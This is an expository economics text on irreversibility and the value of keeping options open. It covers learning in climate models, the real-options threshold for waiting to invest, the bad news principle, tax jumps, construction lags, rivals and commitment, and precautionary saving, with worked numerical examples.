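Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, doubted that society would often want negative emissions, and studied the effect of learning when the inability to make emissions negative never constrains decisions. In their model, people use a product whose accumulated use may cause harm that reduces their later consumption. Better information helps them adjust their later use to the danger. They therefore expect to be better off, worry less about the future and use more now. But their later use also varies more with the news, which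 makes their future consumption riskier from today's point of view. People who are prudent in the economic sense, meaning that they save more when their future is riskier, respond by using less now.

The balance depends on the shape of the utility function *v*. Absolute risk aversion is −*v*″/*v*′ and absolute prudence is −*v*‴/*v*″. Gollier and colleagues found that prudence must be more than twice risk aversion for better information always to reduce early use. If relative risk aversion is a constant α, then α must be below 1. The condition is also sufficient if the risk is small, if the harm can take only two values, or if *v* belongs to a family of functions that includes the common power and logarithmic forms. Outside that family, there is always some risk and some source of news for which better information increases early use.

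Their simulations combine this precautionary effect with a rule that later use cannot be negative. They used a slightly shifted power function and varied how far the news moves the probability of serious harm from one half, up to 0.2 in either direction. With α at 0.5, moving from no news to the most accurate news lowers the best early use from 10 to 4 without the rule, and to less than 2 with it. With α at 1, learning lowers early use, but only when the news is accurate enough for the rule to bind. With α at 2, more accurate news raises early use if the rule is absent. With the rule, it lowers early use at some levels of accuracy and raises it at others.

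In several climate models with logarithmic utility, for which α is 1, learning had little effect on current policy. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the choice of utility function, together with the lack of an irreversibility constraint, may explain this. If so, we can infer little from those results about whether learning would matter under other preferences.

Other work has tried to compare the irreversibility of emissions with that of equipment. Narain and Fisher (1999), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Global Warming*, cite an estimate that 13 to 18 percent of emitted carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for several thousand years. In their model, the accumulation of gas has a stronger effect on the best rate of emissions than sunk abatement capital does. But the agent in that model cannot act on new information, so the comparison doesn't show which irreversibility matters more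 for someone who expects to learn. Saphores and Carr found no simple irreversibility effect when environmental uncertainty is small, because the two irreversibilities have opposing effects. When uncertainty is large enough, they recommend cutting emissions immediately.

Investment in polluting equipment can also be irreversible. *To Build or Not to Build?* (2018) includes irreversible investment in both clean and dirty capital, and in its model a rising carbon tax reduces short-term emissions by discouraging investment in polluting assets. A country that delays abatement may therefore be committing itself to coal plants as well as to a larger stock of greenhouse gas. A simple choice between building an abatement plant and waiting leaves out the commitment to coal plants.

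Most of these models assume that what people learn does not depend on what they do, but people may also learn by acting. *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014) considers people who doubt that emissions cause warming and could test this by changing emissions. Either raising or lowering emissions would be informative, but raising them is irreversible, so even the doubters have a reason to lower them.

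### How widely the effect holds

Narain and colleagues think economists have concluded too much from these counterexamples, because the conditions in the literature are sufficient for the irreversibility effect but not necessary. Salanié and Treich, however, present Epstein's condition as both necessary and sufficient. Both can be right. The condition is necessary to guarantee the effect for every starting belief and every source of news, but a planner with particular beliefs may still find that better information favours the flexible choice without such a guarantee.

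Planners can instead check whether the value of information rises with flexibility in the problem they face. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* gives this as a sufficient condition for the irreversibility effect. The forest meets this condition because information is worth more to a planner who has preserved more of it. But applying the condition requires an independent measure of flexibility, or the claim becomes true by definition again.

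Narain and colleagues accept two kinds of exception. One comes from an example by Xavier Freixas and Jean-Jacques Laffont, in which payoffs rise and fall in waves as the choice increases. Narain and colleagues consider such payoffs unusual, and found that a modest change to the example restores the effect even though the payoffs keep the same irregular shape.

The other is Epstein's savings problem. Narain and colleagues trace its failure to a low elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which means that people are reluctant to let their spending vary over time even when that would raise the total. In the standard utility function this elasticity is 1/α, so a person who dislikes risk must also dislike uneven spending. They therefore ran simulations with preferences that allow the two to vary independently. When the elasticity was above 1, people who expected perfect news always saved at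 least as much as those who expected none, however much they disliked risk. When it was below 1, the prospect of news could reduce saving at both high and low levels of risk aversion.

They therefore attribute this exception to reluctance to shift spending over time, not to risk aversion. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2007) keep the exception in the published version of their argument, *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*. They regard it as a special case because analysts usually just add up an investment's discounted benefits. That is reasonable for a firm or a public project that is small compared with the economy, but less convincing for climate policy, which may change how much whole generations can consume. Gollier and colleagues report estimates of relative risk aversion from 0.1 to 100, and under the standard utility function every value above 1 implies an elasticity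 below 1.

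## Volatility and the value of waiting to invest

A single firm can reasonably add up its discounted profits, and economists have worked out how long such a firm should wait. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1986) asked when a firm should pay an unrecoverable cost for a project whose value fluctuates randomly. Unlike in the forest example, where all the news came at once, the firm learns a little more every day and never knows everything.

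*Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (Pindyck, 1990) starts with a simpler case. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal chance, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the expected revenue is worth $1,100 today, so building now brings an expected profit of $300. If the firm waits a year and builds only if the price rises, its expected profit is $386 in today's money. The textbook rule is to invest whenever a project is worth at least its cost, but following it here would reduce the firm's expected profit by $86.

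### Deriving the rule

Now let the value of the project, *V*, move continuously. Over a short time *dt* it changes by

*dV* = α*V* *dt* + σ*V* *dz*,

where α is the trend, or expected growth rate, σ is the volatility, and *dz* is a random shock with mean zero and variance *dt*. This process is known as geometric Brownian motion. The moves are proportional to *V*, so a project worth 200 rises or falls by twice as much as one worth 100. The firm can pay a fixed cost *I* for the project at any time, and the opportunity never expires. Suppose the firm is neutral towards risk and discounts at an interest rate *r* that is higher than α.

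Let *F*(*V*) be what the opportunity is worth while the firm waits. Waiting brings in no cash, so the only return on the opportunity is its own expected growth, which must equal the interest on its value:

E[*dF*] = *rF* *dt*.

To find the left-hand side, treat the shock as a move of σ*V*√*dt*, up or down with equal chance. If the graph of *F* were a straight line, these moves would cancel on average. But the graph curves upwards, because a firm that can turn the project down gains more from a rise than it loses from an equal fall. The curvature adds ½σ²*V*²*F*″ *dt* on average and the trend adds α*VF*′ *dt*, so

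½σ²*V*²*F*″ + α*VF*′ − *rF* = 0.

A function of the form *F* = *AV*ᵇ solves this equation if

½σ²*b*(*b* − 1) + α*b* − *r* = 0.

The quadratic has one negative root and one root above 1. With the negative root, the opportunity would be worth most when the project was almost worthless, so *b* must be the root above 1.

Let *C* be the value at which the firm should invest. Two boundary conditions hold there. The opportunity must be worth exactly what the firm gets by taking it, so *AC*ᵇ = *C* − *I*. The slopes must also match, so *bAC*ᵇ⁻¹ = 1, because otherwise the firm could gain by investing slightly earlier or later. Multiplying the second condition by *C*/*b* gives *AC*ᵇ = *C*/*b*. The two expressions for *AC*ᵇ must be equal, which gives

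*C* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1).

McDonald and Siegel reach the same formula by comparing all possible thresholds. The time *V* will take to reach a threshold *C* is uncertain, but on average discounting over the delay multiplies the payoff by (*V*/*C*)ᵇ. Suppose *b* is 2 and the project is worth 100 today and costs 100. A plan to invest when the project's value reaches 150 is worth 50 × (100/150)², or about 22 today. Waiting for 200 raises this to 25, but waiting for 300 lowers it to about 22 again, so the firm should invest when the project is worth 200, twice its cost.

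A finished project also pays out cash, such as the rent in Pindyck's example of an apartment building, and a firm gives up this cash while it waits to invest. The payout rate δ is the cash as a share of the project's value. A risk-neutral owner expects a total return of *r* from the payout and the growth in value, so δ = *r* − α.

The table shows results for an interest rate and payout rate of 4 percent each, so the trend is zero. The last two columns are for a project worth exactly its cost today.

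| Volatility | *b* | Invest when value reaches | Worth of the opportunity, per 100 of cost | Chance that the firm ever invests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.37 | 1.4 times cost | 13 | 70% |
| 20% | 2 | 2 times cost | 25 | 50% |
| 40% | 1.37 | 3.7 times cost | 45 | 27% |

With no trend, the project's value is a fair gamble, so the chance that it ever climbs from 100 to 200 is one half. Volatility therefore makes the opportunity to invest more valuable and less likely to be used. In the mid-1980s, after oil prices had fallen and future prices had become less certain, oil companies paid more than ever for offshore leases but spent less on developing them. Pindyck thinks this effect of volatility helps explain why.

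Volatility can also reduce the amount of capacity a firm should build. In a numerical example in Pindyck (1986), *Irreversible Investment, Capacity Choice, and the Value of the Firm*, a firm that is sure of future demand should install 1.5 units of capacity. At 20 percent volatility, each unit is worth more because the firm can leave it idle when demand is weak, and a firm that considered only this would install about 2.3 units. The best amount is only 0.67, because volatility raises the value of being able to add each unit later by more than it raises the value of the unit itself.

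There is an exception if investors dislike risk. In an earlier version of their paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982) point out that such investors may demand a higher return from a more volatile project if its value moves with the stock market. If they do, and the trend in the project's value stays the same, greater volatility can make the opportunity to invest worth less.

### Predictable growth is a separate reason to wait

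A firm may also wait because it expects the project's value to grow. With no volatility and a positive trend, the formula reduces to *C* = *I* × *r*/δ. If the interest rate is 4 percent and the project's value grows by 2 percent a year, the firm should wait until the project is worth twice its cost, even though waiting gives it no new information. The multiple is the same with 20 percent volatility and no growth.

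| Trend per year | Payout rate | Multiple with no volatility | Multiple at 20% volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4% | 8% | 1 | 1.4 |
| 0 | 4% | 1 | 2 |
| 2% | 2% | 2 | 3.4 |
| 3% | 1% | 4 | 6.4 |

As the payout rate approaches zero, the multiple grows without limit, so a firm that gives up nothing by waiting never invests, however profitable the project. A downward trend in the project's value lowers the multiple, but waiting can still be worthwhile when the decline is steep. At an interest rate of 5 percent and a volatility of 20 percent, McDonald and Siegel's 1982 calculations give a multiple of 1.86 with no trend and 1.32 if the project loses 5 percent of its value a year. Even if it loses 25 percent a year, the firm should wait for a multiple of 1.08.

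Economists who confuse the trend with the payout rate can disagree about the direction of an effect. Suppose the interest rate rises from 4 to 8 percent, with volatility at 20 percent. Whether the multiple rises or falls depends on which of the two is held constant. Pindyck holds the payout rate constant, so the trend must rise to 4 percent, and the multiple rises from 2 to 2.8. McDonald and Siegel hold the trend constant, so the payout rate rises to 8 percent, and the multiple falls from 2 to 1.6.

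In all of these cases, α and σ never change, and the firm knows both. The threshold is therefore a single number that doesn't depend on the date, because the firm faces the same prospects whenever the project is worth 150. (Mathematicians call α the drift of the process, but the model has no drift in the sense used here, because its transition function never changes.) The shocks are also permanent, so today's value remains the right starting point for forecasting tomorrow's.

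The rows of the first table therefore describe firms in three different environments, not one firm that expects its environment to change. If volatility jumped from 20 to 40 percent and stayed there, a firm that kept the old threshold of 200 would have an opportunity worth 39 instead of 45. A firm that expected the jump should already have changed its threshold, but the formula can't give the new one. The formula also assumes that the project's value changes continuously, that building takes no time and that no rival can take the project.

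### Why only bad news counts

Because volatility makes both good and bad outcomes more extreme, it is easy to miss that they affect the timing of an investment differently. Bernanke (1980) separated the two effects in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*. His rule is to invest now only if the cost of delay exceeds the chance of regretting the investment times the size of the regret.

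In the widget example, waiting a year loses the first widget, worth $100, but saves about $73 of interest on the $800 investment, so delay costs $27. If the price falls, a firm that has already built will own a factory that cost $800 but is worth $550 next year. Waiting avoids that $250 loss. Since the price has a one-half chance of falling, avoiding the loss is worth $125 on average next year, or $114 today. Subtracting the $27 cost of delay leaves a gain from waiting of $86, calculated from unrounded figures.

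The high price doesn't appear in this sum. If it were $250 instead of $150, building now would bring a profit of $800 and waiting would bring $886. The firm would still gain $86 by waiting, because it will own the factory in the good case either way. If the low price were $30 instead of $50, the gain from waiting would rise to $186. Bernanke proves in general that if a firm is indifferent between investing and waiting, a worse distribution of bad outcomes makes waiting better, whatever happens to the good ones.

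List and Haigh (2010), in *Investment under Uncertainty*, call this the bad news principle, and Maoz credits it to the 1983 published version of Bernanke's paper. The principle is narrower than its name suggests, since good outcomes still raise the value of the opportunity, and making them more likely reduces the chance of regret. Pindyck calculates that the firm should build at once if the chance of a price rise is above 88 percent. The principle also requires that the firm can still benefit from the good outcome after waiting, which may not be possible if a rival builds first.

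### When the odds themselves can change

To explain why investment collapses and recovers over the business cycle, Bernanke needed uncertainty that comes and goes. One of his examples is an energy-importing country whose suppliers have just formed a cartel. Its investors can build energy-intensive or energy-saving machines, but they can't convert one kind into the other.

Suppose energy-using machines earn 10 a year without the cartel and 6 with it, energy-saving machines always earn 8, and the discount factor is 0.9. To simplify Bernanke's version, suppose also that the cartel is equally likely to collapse for good next year or become permanent. Building an energy-saving machine now is worth 80, and building an energy-using one is worth 78. Leaving the money idle for a year and then building the more profitable machine is worth 81, so investors should wait, even though both machines earn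 more than idle money in every year.

In Bernanke's own version, confidence in the cartel grows with each year it survives. Investors may at first keep building energy-using machines because they expect the cartel to fail. Later they become unsure and stop investing. Once the cartel has lasted long enough, they spend all the money they have saved on energy-saving machines at once. A single event can therefore produce a slump and then a boom, even though nothing visible changes after the cartel forms.

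In his doctoral thesis, *Long-term Commitments, Dynamic Optimization, and the Business Cycle*, Bernanke (1979) also studied an economy in which the distribution of returns can change. Each period, there is a fixed probability *q* that a newly drawn distribution replaces the current one. Investors are not told when this happens and must infer it from the returns they see.

If the distribution of returns could never change, investors would learn less from each new observation and have less and less reason to wait for more. When the distribution can change, a run of unusual returns suggests that the old record no longer applies. Investors then rely on a short recent history, so each new return can change their beliefs substantially, and waiting becomes attractive again. Investment can therefore fall sharply even when average returns change little or not at all.

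Bernanke calls this argument informal, but he works through a four-period example with one good outcome and two bad ones that pay the same. The investor assigns probability *q* to a change having just happened. A change leaves the chance of a good outcome the same but makes the investor less sure of it, so a higher *q* reduces irreversible investment. The investor also distinguishes between the two bad outcomes because one may be a sign that the distribution has changed. In his 1983 article, Bernanke likewise assumes that the structure behind the returns can change at random, and concludes that events with uncertain long-run effects can cause investment cycles.

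This is closer to a changing environment than McDonald and Siegel's model is, but the investor still knows how the environment changes. The probability *q* is constant and the new distributions come from a known source, so the whole process is fixed, with a hidden regime. The four-period example also allows only one change. If a new distribution arrived every period, past returns would become outdated, like the trader's news about prices, and the case for waiting would weaken.

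### News about when news will come

In *News About News*, Drazen and Sakellaris (1999) studied investors who are unsure when news about a project will arrive. They found that investors invest less when they learn that information may arrive sooner, even though good news about a project's returns increases investment.

In the widget factory example, suppose the price stays at $100 until it moves to $150 or $50. Building now is worth $300 regardless of when the price moves. If the move is four years away, waiting and building only if the price rises is worth $290, so the firm should build now. If the firm then learns that the price will move after three years, waiting is worth $319, so it should wait. The odds and possible prices are the same in both cases. The earlier move makes the investment opportunity more valuable, as Drazen and Sakellaris also found for a risk-neutral investor, and the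 firm delays investing because of it.

Better information can also lead firms to delay investment. Adams, Chen and colleagues (2025) modelled firms that can't observe their own conditions perfectly and can't reverse their investments. In their model, noisier information narrows the range of conditions in which a firm waits. A government's promise to settle a disputed tax next spring may therefore reduce investment for a while, and so may a better forecasting service.

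### Do firms wait?

The best direct test is Kellogg (2014), *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment*, which compared oil drilling in Texas with the oil price volatility that traders expected, inferred from the prices of options on oil futures. A well costs from a few hundred thousand dollars to several million, and a firm can recover almost none of that after drilling.

Kellogg's 2010 working paper describes a sample of 1,150 wells that 453 firms drilled between 1993 and 2003 to reach oil that older wells had missed. He kept only fields with a single operator, so that no firm had to race a neighbour for the same oil. No producer was large enough to affect the price. Output from a typical well halves within seven months, so short-dated futures cover most of the period that matters to the firm.

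Besides testing whether drilling fell when volatility rose, Kellogg built a model of the best time to drill when volatility varies over time, and compared the response it implied with what firms did. In his main specification the two were very close. Other assumptions changed the size of the estimated response but left it broadly similar, as long as he measured volatility from option prices. When he used past price movements instead, the estimated response was weaker and imprecise. That may help explain why earlier studies of mines, refineries and offshore fields, which relied on past prices, found mixed results. He also found that a firm that ignored changes in volatility would lose a significant amount of money.

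Most of these firms were small and drilled in old fields, so the result may not carry over to a car maker choosing a new plant. It is strong evidence that firms can respond to volatility about as much as they should in theory when they can get a good measure of it from a market, but weaker evidence about changes that aren't priced in any market.

Dibiasi, Mikosch and Sarferaz (2025), in *Uncertainty Shocks, Adjustment Costs, and Firm Beliefs*, covered a wider range of firms by presenting managers from a representative sample with a scenario in which uncertainty rises. The managers lowered their expected investment, employment and production in the short and medium run. The costs of adjusting capital and labour helped explain the differences between firms, as they should if managers wait because mistakes are hard to undo. Because the scenario was hypothetical, the answers show only what managers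 expect to do. In List and Haigh's experiment on investment timing, both students and professional traders generally responded to changes in uncertainty, according to Kellogg.

Campello and Kankanhalli (2022), in *Corporate Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, reviewed the wider literature and found general agreement that uncertainty leads firms to cut fixed investment. They warn that many studies have trouble separating uncertainty from bad prospects, since wars and financial crises bring both, and either would reduce investment. They suggest also looking at sales of assets. Worse prospects should make a firm more willing to sell a plant, while greater uncertainty should make it delay the sale, because selling is also hard to reverse. Few researchers have studied how uncertainty affects such sales.

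## When change rewards early commitment: jumps, delays and rivals

The standard waiting threshold applies when the opportunity never expires, the factory takes no time to build and the firm has no rivals. If any of these conditions fails, uncertainty can become a reason to commit sooner.

### Tax rules that change in jumps

Governments often leave a tax rule unchanged for years and then change it a lot. Hassett and Metcalf (1999), in *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy*, compared a policy that fluctuates continuously, as project values do in the standard model, with one that jumps at random dates. In their simulations, more uncertainty lowered total investment when policy fluctuated continuously but could raise it when policy jumped, because firms that expected a jump had less to gain from delay.

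The widget factory shows how this can happen. It costs $800 to build, and a widget sells for $100 now and will sell for either $150 or $50 from next year. Suppose the government always refunds 7.5 percent of the cost through an investment tax credit. Building now brings an expected profit of $360. Waiting a year and building only if the price rises brings an expected $414, so the firm should wait.

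Now suppose the credit is equally likely to be 15 percent or zero each year. The average credit is unchanged, and waiting still brings $414. But in a year with the credit, building now brings $420, so the firm should build at once. In a year without it, building now brings only $300, so the firm should wait. The switching credit therefore leads to immediate investment half the time, while the steady credit never does.

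The firm invests early because a credit at its upper level can only stay there or fall. If the credit were instead 7.5 percent now and equally likely to jump to 15 percent or drop to zero next year, the firm would again compare $360 with $414 and wait. A credit that follows geometric Brownian motion with no trend is similar, since today's level is always the best forecast of tomorrow's. The result therefore seems to depend both on the jumps and on firms expecting worse terms later. Hassett and Metcalf (1994) stated without qualification in the working paper that tax uncertainty speeds up investment, but in the published version they claim only that it can.

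Stokey (2013), in *Wait-and-See*, found that uncertainty about a single tax reform makes firms wait. In her model, a firm receives a steady flow of projects, such as sites for new shops, that no other firm can use. It can store them, but it must choose the size of each investment once and for all, and the cost rises ever faster with size. Unless the firm already knows the new tax rate, it always invests nothing for some period just before the reform.

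Suppose a shop of size *s* costs *s*²/2 to build and earns 10*s* over its life before tax. A coming reform will set the tax on those earnings at 20 or 40 percent, with equal probability. The best size is 8 at the lower rate and 6 at the higher one, so a firm that waits to learn the rate makes an average profit of 25, before subtracting the income it loses by opening late. A firm that builds before it knows the rate should choose a size of 7, for an average profit of 24.5. Waiting therefore gains 0.5, minus the lost income. The lost income shrinks towards zero as the reform approaches, while the 0.5 stays the same, so waiting is better once the reform is close enough.

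In Stokey's numerical example, the tax rate is 20 percent and will become either 22 or 42 percent in six months, with roughly equal probability. The firm stops investing for those six months and then uses its stored projects in a burst. Storing them gives the firm about 42 percent of what it would have gained by knowing the new rate from the start, although that gain is small.

The tax in this example is certain to rise, yet the firm doesn't hurry to build before the reform. Stokey's tax falls on the revenue from all capital, including capital installed before the reform, so investing early doesn't protect the firm from the higher rate. This is the most important difference between the two models, because a firm receives an investment credit when it invests and can secure the current terms by investing early. If the reform were going to abolish a credit for new shops instead, Stokey's firm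 would have a reason to build beforehand.

The date of the change matters too. When Stokey makes it random, the firm stores projects only if the reform is likely enough to come soon. Otherwise it would give up income for an unknown number of years to avoid a mistake of fixed size. Her result also requires the projects to be exclusive, at least for a while. If several investors could use the same site, each would try to be first and none would wait.

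There is some evidence that firms wait when the future is uncertain. Stokey cites a study by Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook, who found in data from many countries that firms invest substantially less in election years. *Investment Responses to Tax Policy Under Uncertainty* (Guceri and Albinowski, 2019) compares two very similar subsidies that one country introduced two years apart, one in a stable period and the other in a very uncertain one. Firms exposed to the uncertainty waited despite the generous subsidy, while firms sheltered from it still responded strongly. So a credit that may not last can fail to speed up investment by firms that have other reasons to wait.

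### Factories that take years to build

The bad news principle holds only if a firm that waits can still profit from good outcomes, which is less likely when construction is slow. A firm that orders a factory only after demand has risen will miss some of the best years while the factory is being built.

Bar-Ilan and Strange (1996) showed that with such a lag, more uncertainty about demand can hasten investment. In their model, the firm can abandon a project after starting it. Jeon and Nishihara (2025), in *Certainty equivalent and uncertainty premium of time-to-build*, explain that this option prevents the worst losses and so strengthens the incentive to invest.

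Suppose the widget factory takes a year to build, with $100 due when the firm orders it and $700 on delivery. The firm will know the permanent price by the delivery date. The table shows the expected profit in today's money.

| Price from next year | Order now, can cancel | Order now, cannot cancel | Wait a year, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 for certain | $264 | $264 | $240 |
| $150 or $50 | $332 | $264 | $347 |
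| $200 or $0 | $582 | $264 | $574 |

A firm that can cancel should order now if the price is certain, wait if it is moderately uncertain, and order now if it is very uncertain. Once the bad price is low enough for the firm to cancel, an even lower price does no further harm, because the firm loses only its $100 deposit, but a higher good price still makes a missed year more expensive. A firm that can't cancel should wait in both uncertain cases, and gains more by waiting when the spread is wider.

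This example has the same pattern that Maoz (2008) derived in *Time-to-Build and the Inverse U-Shape Investment-Uncertainty Relationship* from a modified version of Bar-Ilan and Strange's model. Uncertainty always discourages investment if the lag is short, but if the lag is long enough, the relationship is an upside-down U. An earlier version, *Lags, Convexity and the Investment-Uncertainty Relationship*, specifies that the upside-down U describes the profit level at which the firm invests, which first rises with uncertainty and then falls. The longer the lag, the wider the range in which more uncertainty hastens investment.

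A lag isn't enough to produce this reversal in the standard model. Jeon and Nishihara's formula for a firm that can't abandon its project, written in the notation used earlier, is

*C* = *I* × *b*/(*b* − 1) × *e*^(δ*h*),

where *h* is the lag in years, δ is the payout rate and *C* is the value that a finished project must reach before the firm invests. With a payout rate of 4 percent and a lag of eight years, the last term is about 1.38. It raises the multiple from 2 to 2.8 at 20 percent volatility and from 3.7 to 5.1 at 40 percent. Volatility still delays investment, and by the same proportion as before.

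Uncertainty about the lag itself has the opposite effect. At 10 percent interest, $1,000 received in exactly two years is worth $826 today. If the payment is equally likely to arrive at once or in four years, it is worth $842, because arriving two years early adds more to its present value ($174) than arriving two years late takes away ($143). For this reason, Jeon and Nishihara find that an uncertain lag always makes investment more attractive than a fixed one of the same average length.

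Greater uncertainty can bring investment forward even when a firm has no option to abandon it. In *Time-to-Build and Capacity Choice*, Bar-Ilan, Sulem and Zanello (2000) modelled an electricity company that must meet demand and can never abandon a plant. Each kilowatt of shortage costs it $250 a year, and each idle kilowatt costs $100. Demand grows by an average of 350 megawatts a year. If a plant takes one year to build, raising the standard deviation of demand from 10 to 450 megawatts delays the next plant by about a year. If a plant takes eight years to build, the same increase brings construction forward slightly.

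A company that can build quickly can soon correct a shortage, so it worries mainly about building plants it doesn't need. If building takes eight years, the company has to worry about shortages too, and the two concerns roughly cancel. With no discounting, they cancel exactly for any lag longer than about ten months, so the best plan doesn't depend on how uncertain demand is. In this model, long lags do more to remove the effect of uncertainty than to make it a reason to build sooner.

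How much the option to abandon matters in practice depends on when firms can use it. In *Investment under uncertainty with implementation delay*, the option comes from the time between deciding on a project and carrying it out. Jeon and Nishihara cite data on American commercial buildings showing that developers abandon about a third of projects during planning but finish more than 99 percent of those that reach construction. Planning early may therefore be a cheap way to keep a project available, while starting to build is close to a final commitment.

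The option to abandon a project can also favour starting early when a firm would learn nothing by waiting. Crouzet and Eberly give the example of a drug company that can't find out whether a drug works without running trials. More uncertainty then raises the value of being able to stop after a bad result, and investment can rise.

### Rivals who may get there first

The simplest way to add rivals to the standard model is to give the opportunity a hazard rate λ, the chance per year that somebody else takes it. This adds λ to the interest rate in the equation for *b*, because a firm that waits risks losing the opportunity as well as postponing the profit. With an interest rate of 4 percent, no trend, 20 percent volatility and a λ of 20 percent, the firm should invest when the project is worth 1.33 times its cost, compared with twice its cost without rivals. Doubling the volatility raises this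 threshold to 1.8 times the cost, compared with 3.7 without rivals, so uncertainty still delays investment, but much less.

Real rivals choose when to act, and they respond to the same news. Grenadier (2002), in *Option Exercise Games*, modelled firms that decide when to add capacity, taking one another's plans into account. In the model, competition drastically erodes the value of waiting, so firms invest when a project's net present value is very close to zero. A monopolist can wait for strong demand and keep the profit, but in a competitive market rivals respond to strong demand by adding capacity, which lowers the price.

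Competitive firms may still need a price above their costs before they build, because entry by rivals will limit how high future prices can rise, while nothing limits how far they can fall. The net present value already allows for the capacity that rivals will add, which is partly why it is low.

Mason and Weeds (2003) show in *Can Greater Uncertainty Hasten Investment?* that greater uncertainty can make the first firm invest earlier, so pre-emption can do more than offset some of the delay caused by uncertainty. They study two firms that can each invest once, where each firm's income depends on whether the other has invested. One of their examples is a pair of shops on the same street, which compete for customers but may also attract more shoppers together.

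Neither owner can pick the best moment to open first, because the other would open just before then. The first shop therefore opens as soon as leading is worth as much as following. Suppose the second shop will earn half of what a lone shop on the street would earn, and its arrival will raise the first shop's income by half. With the same interest rate and no trend, the first shop opens when the value of a lone shop reaches 97 percent of the cost at 10 percent volatility, or 94 percent at 20 percent volatility. The owner accepts an apparent loss because the second shop will probably bring more customers later.

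Greater volatility makes the second owner wait for a higher value, but it also makes large rises more likely. In this example, greater volatility adds more to the expected benefit of being joined than to the value of coming second, so both owners are more eager to open first. The effect is small and depends on the externality. If the second shop instead halves the first one's income, the threshold rises from 107 to 133 percent of the cost, and uncertainty causes delay as usual.

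Mason and Weeds also find that more uncertainty can bring the first investment forward by switching the outcome between firms investing at the same time and one after the other. The leader ignores the harm or benefit to the follower and invests earlier than is best for the two firms together.

*Racing with a rearview mirror* (Klein, Marlats and Ménager, 2026) combines rivalry and delay in a model of a research race where results arrive some time after the spending that produced them. Investors want to see the results of earlier spending before spending more, but risk losing the race while they wait. In equilibrium they alternate between stretches of declining investment and complete breaks, and the breaks disappear if results arrive quickly enough.

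### Binding other people and oneself

In all the cases so far, a firm commits early because it may lose something by waiting. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can also gain from losing options, because the loss changes what others expect them to do. The trader's private intention to go east would not influence the buyer, and the delivery contract does so only if the buyer knows about it and believes that the trader can't easily get out of it.

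In *Quantifying the Strategic Option Value of Technology Investments*, Smit and Trigeorgis try to weigh this benefit against the value of waiting. They mention that when the compact disc was introduced, Philips could have built a large plant to discourage Sony and others from building their own. Philips would have learned more about whether customers wanted the discs by waiting, but a plant built after its rivals' plants could not have deterred them.

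Suppose two firms have no production costs, and the market price is *A* minus their total output. If both choose their output after learning *A*, each produces *A*/3 and earns *A*²/9. If one firm visibly commits to an output of 6 beforehand, the other earns the most by producing (*A* − 6)/2, and the committed firm earns 3 × (*A* − 6). The table shows the committed firm's average profit when *A* averages 12.

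| Possible values of *A* | Commit before learning *A* | Wait, then choose together |
|---|---|---|
| 12 for certain | 18 | 16 |
| 9 or 15 | 18 | 17 |
| 6 or 18 | 18 | 20 |

The commitment is valuable because it makes the rival produce less. Uncertainty raises the value of waiting but not the value of committing, so the firm should commit only if *A* varies by less than about 4.2 in either direction.

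Rivals' responses also matter. In this example outputs are strategic substitutes, so aggressive behaviour by one firm makes the other less aggressive. With strategic complements, such as prices in a price war, aggression provokes more aggression. Smit and Trigeorgis therefore suggest that early research spending is more likely to be worthwhile if the firm keeps the benefits to itself and actions are substitutes, or if the benefits are shared and actions are complements. A commitment that provokes rivals can leave a firm worse off than if it had made no commitment.

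People also make commitments to influence their own later behaviour. Suppose somebody is deciding in January how to control their December spending. The right amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 40 to 60, and they will learn it only in December, when they know they will be tempted to spend 6 too much. If the harm from a mistake is the square of its size, the average harm is 36 with complete freedom and about 33 if they fix the amount at 50 in advance. A spending limit of 54 reduces it to about 22, because they can still spend less when their needs are low, and the limit curbs overspending when their needs are higher.

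Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) studied this problem in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*. Their savers value flexibility because, as in Kreps's work, they will learn more about their needs, but they also value commitment because they expect to be tempted. Under a condition on how needs are distributed, the best rule sets a minimum level of saving and leaves savers free to save more. Otherwise, it may be more complicated. Any such rule also needs enforcement, since a locked savings account does little for someone who can borrow against it.

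More variable needs strengthen the case for flexibility here too. If the right amount in December could be anywhere from 30 to 70, fixing spending at 50 would produce an average loss of 133, while the loss with no limit would still be 36. The best spending limit would rise to 64, with a loss of 29, only a little better than no limit.

There are therefore two separate reasons to commit early. First, jumps, construction lags and rivals can make change itself a reason not to wait, because a firm that waits may lose a tax credit, a period of high demand or the project. Second, a binding choice can influence a rival or one's later self in a way that a reversible choice can't, but that influence has to be worth more than the ability to adapt.

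## Savings, money and other general-purpose resources

A saver who is uncertain about the future must decide how much to save and in what form. Income may fall, which would make each unit of savings more valuable, so the saver has a reason to save more. Economists call this motive precaution. The saver may also learn later what is worth buying, which is a reason to hold money instead of goods such as fuel or furniture. Economists call this motive liquidity. One bank balance can serve both motives, but only liquidity concerns keeping options open.

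### Saving against a bad year

Suppose somebody earns 1 this year and will earn either 0.5 or 1.5 next year, with equal chance. Savings earn no interest, the person doesn't discount the future, and they will spend everything they have next year. If next year's income were certain to be 1, they would save nothing. With the risk, they should save the amount *s* at which

*u*′(1 − *s*) = ½*u*′(0.5 + *s*) + ½*u*′(1.5 + *s*),

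where *u*′ is marginal utility, the value of a little extra spending.

With logarithmic utility, *u*′ is 1 divided by spending. Before any saving, a little extra spending is worth 1 this year and an average of ½ × (2 + 0.67) = 1.33 next year, so the person should move some money to next year. The equation gives savings of about 0.11. With the quadratic utility function 2*c* − *c*²/2, where *c* is spending, marginal utility is the straight line 2 − *c*. Without saving, it is 1.5 in a bad year and 0.5 in a good one. The average is 1, the same as this year, so the person saves nothing.

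The person with quadratic utility still dislikes the risk, and would give up about 0.12 of next year's income to avoid it. Risk aversion is therefore not enough to make people save more. Leland (1968) showed in *Saving and Uncertainty* that their utility must also have a positive third derivative. The graph of marginal utility then bends upwards, so a bad year raises the value of extra spending by more than an equally good year lowers it. Miles Kimball named this property prudence in 1990.

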